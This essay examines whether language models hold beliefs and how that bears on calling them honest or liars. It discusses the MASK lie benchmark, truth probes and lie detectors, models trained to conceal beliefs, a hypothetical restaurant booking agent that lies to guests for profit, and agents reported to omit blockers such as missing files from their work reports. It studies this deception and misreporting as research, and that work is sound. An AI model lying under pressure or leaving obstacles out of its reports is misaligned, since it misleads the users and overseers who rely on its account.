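*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses what it calls the "robustness strategy", the argument that models lack minds because their humanlike behaviour breaks down too easily. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this argument for capable models, at least in the situations they tested. They also point out that people contradict themselves and are swayed by wording, yet we don't conclude that people have no beliefs.

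But consistent behaviour doesn't prove belief. A spreadsheet could estimate a patient's risk of kidney disease from his age and blood pressure, then compare it with whatever threshold, odds or costs we type in. Its answers would perfectly fit a single risk estimate. The language models are more impressive because they read ordinary prose and apply the same rule to werewolves as to patients, but the test doesn't distinguish a believer from a good calculator.

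The model's choices in the experiment also didn't succeed or fail, because nobody paid out on the bets or screened a patient based on what it wrote. A model that consistently mistook healthy patients for sick ones could be just as predictable as an accurate one. Under success semantics, we can use the choices to work out what the state would be about if the instructed goals were the model's own. But the choices don't show that success shaped the state, so we have to look at training for evidence of that.

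The tests also do not distinguish a belief that the patient has kidney disease from a belief that a good doctor would diagnose it, since both would usually lead to the same 16 answers.

Yamin and colleagues proved that if a model passes both parts of their test, its choices look exactly like those of some roughly rational agent who believes what the model says. They describe passing as closer to failing to refute a reported belief than to proving that the model holds it. A sufficiently sophisticated agent that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

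An interpretationist would say that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour by treating it as rational, whatever its history. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives this view some chance of being right should count predictable behaviour as some evidence of belief. That seems fair. The 16 prompts are better evidence of this kind than an invented name such as "Marion Starlight", because they vary the goal while keeping the facts of the case the same.

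Defenders of success semantics accept this as part of what belief requires, but they also want a belief's truth to explain why the actions based on it succeed. An interpretationist can reply that if we assume a system is rational, we already expect its true beliefs to help it get what it wants. The two views then disagree mainly about systems that are easy to predict but have never had anything to gain or lose.

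In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers offers a way to discuss models without settling this dispute. A system has a "quasi-belief" that it is raining if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it is raining. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that interpretationists define belief this way, while Chalmers stipulates the definition for a new word. Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He also thinks a core of consistent behaviour is enough for quasi-beliefs, even if a model is erratic elsewhere.

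On this usage, Smolin and Wilder's number measures the strength of a quasi-belief, and a critic of machine minds can agree.

### Who would hold the belief?

So far we have talked about what "the model" believes, but the same weights may be used in millions of conversations at once. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews several candidates for what has the beliefs.

| Candidate | Difficulty |
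|---|---|
| The model, meaning its weights and architecture | It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different ones |
| The hardware that runs it | Several computers may handle one conversation, and one computer may handle many |
| The model as it runs in a single conversation, called a virtual instance | The service may switch to another model halfway through |
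| The whole conversation, whichever models take part, called a thread | The believer is then spread over different models |

Chalmers favours the thread. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all four, because he thinks almost nothing except the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the model also carries forward the results of its earlier processing. When Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the first hundred, it can draw on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. They think this supports the virtual instance.

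They also take seriously the idea that the characters a model plays could have beliefs. Further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, can make a model behave like a villain in unrelated conversations. Such a persona seems to be a lasting feature of the model, so one might attribute beliefs to the persona within one conversation or across all the conversations in which it appears.

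Success semantics suggests looking for the state that would guide different actions if the goal were different. Smolin and Wilder came close to doing this directly. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case without deciding on a probability, then copied the reasoning and continued each copy with a different question. We can't do this with people, because a person can't face the same choice twice from exactly the same state of mind.

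When each copy gave a probability, about half of the variation in answers to the same case came from differences between lines of reasoning. With the same weights and case, one line of reasoning might lead to answers near 20% and another to answers near 50%. Decisions and stated probabilities usually predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning, but they still did so to some extent when the reasoning differed, so the conversations had something in common.

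In the main experiment, the model received 16 prompts in separate conversations and was asked to reason before each answer. The hidden number therefore measures what the model tends to conclude about a patient, but in a particular conversation the model may reach a different conclusion and act on it.

Some beliefs may therefore belong to a model's weights, and others to a single conversation. The model's information about Australia's capital is in its weights and can guide its answers in any conversation. Its suspicion that Jamie is a werewolf forms as it reads and reasons about one game, and another copy may conclude that Jamie can be trusted. There may be no single answer to what the weights believe about Jamie, but there can still be one for each conversation.

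## What follows for calling a model honest or a liar?

Suppose one copy of a model is playing Werewolf and concludes that Jamie is a werewolf, then tells the other players that Jamie can be trusted. We would be tempted to call it a liar. If another copy says the same thing because it has wrongly concluded that Jamie is innocent, it has made an honest mistake. The statement is false both times, so the difference must be in what each copy believed.

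Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties that are easy to confuse:

- A system is truthful if everything it states is true.
- It is honest if it believes everything it states.
- It is undeluded if everything it believes is true.

An honest system with true beliefs must be truthful. But we can check whether a statement is true without asking what the speaker believed, so even a printed timetable can be more or less truthful. To check honesty, we have to compare the statement with the speaker's belief.

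Honesty and truthfulness can each occur without the other. Someone who unknowingly reads you a departure time from an outdated timetable is honest but says something false. Someone who wants you to miss your train but has misread the timetable may tell you the right time by mistake.

By this definition, a system with no beliefs isn't honest when it states something, because it doesn't believe what it states. It isn't a liar either, at least in the usual sense of someone who says what she believes to be false and wants her hearer to accept it. So a model that never lies may still not be honest.

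### One false answer from four systems

Suppose the last train leaves at 22:40, and four systems each write, "The last train leaves at 23:10."

Suppose a pretrained model continues a short story by writing a lie for a barman who wants a guest to stay. The barman is lying, but the model has only produced a likely next line. On Whyte's principle, the model's states are about text, and the barman's claim contradicts none of them.

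Suppose a diner tells a chat model how much she would like to stay until eleven, and the model writes that her train leaves late enough for that. Training on human ratings has made the model agreeable, and its answer succeeds if she likes it, regardless of when the train leaves. If nothing else the model does depends on the true time, it has no belief about the time that its answer could contradict, so the answer is closer to what Frankfurt called bullshit than to lying.

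A restaurant's booking agent, whose goal is to raise the evening's takings, tells every guest that a train still runs after 22:45. It then orders taxis for 22:45, to sell rides to people who can no longer get home by train, and cancels the shuttles to the station after 22:30. Both decisions raise takings only if the last train has gone by 22:45. By Whyte's principle, the state that produced these decisions has the content that the last train has gone by 22:45, which contradicts what the agent told the guests.

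The fourth system gives one time or the other, depending on small changes in the question's wording. When it orders taxis, its choices follow neither answer.

| System | Does it have a belief that the answer contradicts? | Could the answer be a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model continuing a story | No | No |
| Chat model pleasing a rater | Only if the true time guides something else it does | Only in that case |
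| Booking agent that relies on the opposite | Yes | Yes, if it also meant to mislead |
| System with no settled state | No | No |

The booking agent's case also depends on its intentions. If it would have told the truth to guests who were staying anyway, we can conclude that it gave the others a false time to keep them there.

Evans and colleagues use "lie" more broadly for AI systems. They apply it to a false statement that some process has strongly selected because it benefits the speaker, with little or no pressure towards truth. The chat model's answer may well be a lie in this sense. Their reason is practical, since a diner who misses her train is just as badly off if the system that misled her had no beliefs. But the two systems need different repairs. Better ratings might fix the chat model, whereas the booking agent already has the right time and uses it.

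### Acting as though one had observed it

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of belief that refers only to behaviour. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an agent believes a claim if

1. it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim is false.

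Their example is a game between a signaller and an attacker. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats, and the attacker sees this before deciding whether to attack. The attacker earns 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. The signaller earns 2 points if it isn't attacked, plus 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

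If the attacker attacks only those who retreat, a weak signaller earns 1 point by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends. The attacker can't do better by changing its policy, because nine out of ten signallers who defend are strong. When a weak signaller defends, the attacker holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong. If it had seen that the signaller was weak, it would have attacked. By the definition, the attacker falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

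The definition of deception builds on this. The signaller deceives the attacker if it intentionally causes the attacker's decision, the attacker has a false belief, and the signaller doesn't share that belief. The test for intention is similar to the one we used for the booking agent. If the attacker were certain to hold back, a weak signaller would retreat and earn 3 points, so its reason for defending is to prevent the attack.

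This definition is close to success semantics. Holding back succeeds only if the signaller is strong, so Whyte's principle also gives the attacker's state that content. The definition is precise enough for a computer to apply. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks every possible setting of a small game for deception, and used it to keep an agent from learning deceptive policies.

But the game already shows some of the definition's weaknesses. The signaller defends whether it is weak or strong, so by the second condition it has no belief about its own strength, even though it has just observed it. It counts as a deceiver only because the definition of deception doesn't require it to believe the opposite of what it signals. A thorough liar, who behaves the same way whatever the facts are, would likewise seem to have no belief about them. Success semantics handles this better because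 it also considers what the signaller would do if it wanted something else. If offered an expensive suit of armour, for example, a weak signaller might buy it while a strong one might not.

The stakes can also distort which belief the definition assigns. Suppose that attacking a strong signaller loses 20 points, attacking a weak one gains 1, and holding back gains nothing. An attacker who thinks there is only a 10% chance that the signaller is strong should hold back, because attacking would lose 1.1 points on average. It then acts as though it had observed a strong signaller, so under the definition it believes the signaller is strong, even though it thinks this is probably false.

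It is also unclear what would count as a language model observing that a claim is true. We could write in the prompt that the last train leaves at 22:40, but the model might treat this as a fact, as part of a story or as an instruction about what to say.

### Asking the same question with and without pressure

The best-known test of honesty in language models takes a simpler approach. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently. They wrote about 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

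The model receives a pressure prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. In separate conversations, it answers neutral questions about the same claim three times, and also answers two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Another language model identifies the position each reply takes. The reply under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts a consistent neutral answer. It doesn't count as a lie if it is evasive or if the model's neutral answers are inconsistent.

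| Model | Share of examples with a lie |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since released much more capable ones, so the figures are mainly useful for understanding the method. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so MASK measures something that tests of factual knowledge don't measure.

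The honesty score is the share of examples in which a model doesn't lie. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model in the main comparison was plainly honest in more than 46% of examples. The rest of the score came from evasions and from questions on which a model had no consistent view. Our fourth system, which has no settled state, would get a perfect score. Ren and colleagues also found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, which gives them more opportunities to contradict themselves and may explain part of the negative correlation.

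They checked the method by asking GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether its earlier reply had been true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. This is some support, but anyone who knew the facts could recognize that the earlier reply was false without having told the lie.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raise the more serious problem that a model may treat a test prompt as fiction. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House, and nobody else knows about a security incident. The president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but also described itself snapping to attention and locking eyes with the president. It seems to have been writing fiction, in which case its false answer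 wasn't a lie. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly rated them implausible. Ren and colleagues had tried to exclude obvious role-play, but capable models may detect it more easily than the people who write the tests.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, whereas with the MASK characters, telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always worked. If we compared Gemini's claim to be Qwen with its answer to a neutral question, we would find a contradiction and call the claim a lie. Smith and colleagues think it is better to say that Gemini came to believe the prompt.

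A neutral answer is also an output produced in a particular context, and a chat model has learned to give neutral answers that people approve of. Repeating the question shows that the answer is stable, but not that the model relies on it for anything else. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) infers beliefs from behaviour but similarly concedes that question-answering is a "narrow window" on them.

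There is evidence that capable models' stated probabilities predict their choices, so a neutral answer from such a model is a reasonable guide to what it would act on. We could improve the test by giving the model a task that depends on the fact. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents because the best evidence of deception is an action that contradicts what the agent has said.

### Probes as lie detectors

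If we can't trust what a model says, we might try to read its beliefs from its activations. But probes for truth can fail on negated sentences, as we have seen, and this failure is hard to fix. In the original experiment, described in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on other subjects and tested them on scientific statements. The probes classified 81 to 83% of the statements correctly, but only 37 to 41% of the negations. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the positive statements, including the scientific ones, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the scientific negations rose to only 53 to 60%, when guessing would give about 50%.

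They also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that doesn't need anyone to label statements as true or false. The probe reads a sentence and its negation and gives each a number between 0 and 1. Training lowers the penalty

(1 − p − q)² + (the smaller of p and q)²,

where p is the number for the sentence and q is the number for its negation. The penalty is zero if one number is 1 and the other is 0, as they should be if the probe detects truth. But it is also zero if the probe gives 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one. At the last layer of the network, the probe averaged 0.97 for positive sentences and 0.04 for negative ones, although only about half of each were true. Its accuracy was 55%.

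Even an accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The man's forecasts are accurate, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own predictions. So we need to know how the model itself uses the information that a probe extracts.

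Researchers who test lie detectors have a related difficulty. They need examples of lies, but to identify a lie they must already know what the model believes, which is what the detector is for. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or it might have learned to produce the sentence automatically.

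Cooney, Africa and Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore trained 13 models of their own whose written reasoning mentions the hidden belief. One of them treats every user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" and "I was very pleased" into French, it uses the feminine forms *allée* and *contente*. When asked directly whether the user is male or female, it answers that it has no information. The translation is correct only if the user is a woman, so the model relies on what it denies knowing, as the booking agent did with its taxis.

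The researchers also checked whether the belief affected tasks unlike those in training. Models of this kind built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the supposed gender in 78% of these tasks. This is much better evidence of belief than a remark in the reasoning, because the training included examples of the reasoning.

The table gives the detectors' median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies they catch and the share of honest answers they correctly label honest. Random guessing scores 0.5.

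| Detector | When a prompt tells the model to lie | When training has taught it to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Yes-or-no replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, but Cooney and colleagues had selected those models because their reasoning reveals what they believe. They conclude that current detectors may help with a wider investigation but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

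Probes can also fail when models role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters who reject well-known facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, especially at telling right answers from wrong ones given under the same character prompt. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

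### The obstacle that the report left out

A recent case involves an omission rather than a false statement. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception". To justify the word "deception", we would need to know at least that the model believed it had been blocked.

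Suppose a user asks an agent to add up a company's sales from four quarterly files. The third file is missing, and the agent gets an error message when it tries to open it. The agent reports a yearly total without mentioning the missing file. The error message was part of its input, but that doesn't show that it believed the file was missing, any more than an unread letter on my desk shows that I know what is in it.

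The agent's next actions are better evidence. If it searched other folders, or estimated the third quarter from the other three, its actions made sense only if the file was missing. If it just added up the numbers it had found, it may never have detected that the file was missing.

We could then copy the agent's work just before it writes the report and give each copy a different goal. One has to list what it needs from a colleague, another has to estimate how long a complete answer would take, and the last can bet on whether the total includes all four quarters. If the first asks for the third file, the second allows time to find it, and the last bets that the total is incomplete, a single state seems to guide all three. Their actions succeed only if the file is missing. As a control, we would repeat the test with the file restored. Researchers with access to the activations could also alter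 the state and see whether the copies change their plans.

OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduces the omissions. If the instructions only require a model to report obstacles, they don't identify the obstacle it met, so the model must have been able to recover that information when it wrote the report. The model may already have believed it had been blocked and, without the instructions, would have left that out. Or the instructions may have led it to check its work again, and it noticed the error message only then. We could distinguish these explanations by looking for signs of the belief in what the model did before it began the report.

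Even if the model believed it was blocked, it may not have meant to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues compare an opossum, which plays dead by instinct, with a poker player, who bluffs because of what her opponent will think. A model might leave out obstacles from habit, because reports of finished work earned higher rewards in training. We could test this by telling the model that the user already knows about the missing file. If it omits obstacles only when the user doesn't know about them, the omission depends on what the user will believe, as a bluff does. If it omits them either way, habit is the better explanation.

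Most of the methods above would miss this case. MASK deliberately excludes omissions, and a probe for false sentences would not flag a report in which every sentence is true. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false, so even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception.

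### Which standard to use

Evans and colleagues propose setting belief aside and requiring AI systems to be truthful. They would hold developers accountable for "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. All four of our systems can violate this standard, although we would probably excuse the pretrained model because it was writing fiction. The standard also closes some loopholes in a rule that requires only honesty. A developer could escape such a rule by building a system so opaque that nobody can tell what it believes. A system rewarded both for passing honesty checks and for saying something false might also come to believe the falsehood, which Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion".

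Truthfulness also has drawbacks as a standard. Somebody has to know what is true, and the people who judge this may be wrong or have political motives. An agent can also meet the standard by staying silent, so the agent with the missing file would pass. Evans and colleagues suggest follow-up questions as a partial remedy. If the user asks whether the total covers all four quarters, a truthful agent has to admit the gap or refuse to answer.

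People who test models usually work with behavioural belief, as Ren and colleagues do. This is enough to show that a model gives one answer to a neutral questioner and another to customers of the company using it. A buyer would want to know that whichever theory of belief is right. Smith and colleagues defend a similar, interpretationist approach, but they warn that it works less well for language models than for animals. We can usually guess that a dog wants food, but we are often unsure of both a model's goals and its beliefs.

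The strictest option is to reserve "honest" and "liar" for systems whose states guide successful action. The chat model that misled the diner then wouldn't count as lying, which may seem too lenient, but its developer also couldn't call it honest on the grounds that it has no beliefs to contradict. The strict usage also picks out the systems that are most dangerous when they mislead us, because a system that acts on the truth while telling us something else can take our mistake into account when it plans.

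These standards suit different purposes, and a regulator could use more than one. Truthfulness is the better minimum for anything that answers the public, because a court can check whether a train time is correct without deciding what the model believes. For agents that book taxis, edit files and report on their own work, developers should also compare what the agent reports with what its actions relied on, which they can often do using an ordinary record of those actions. If an agent reports a total as complete after spending ten minutes searching for a missing file, the record is better evidence of dishonesty than any current probe.
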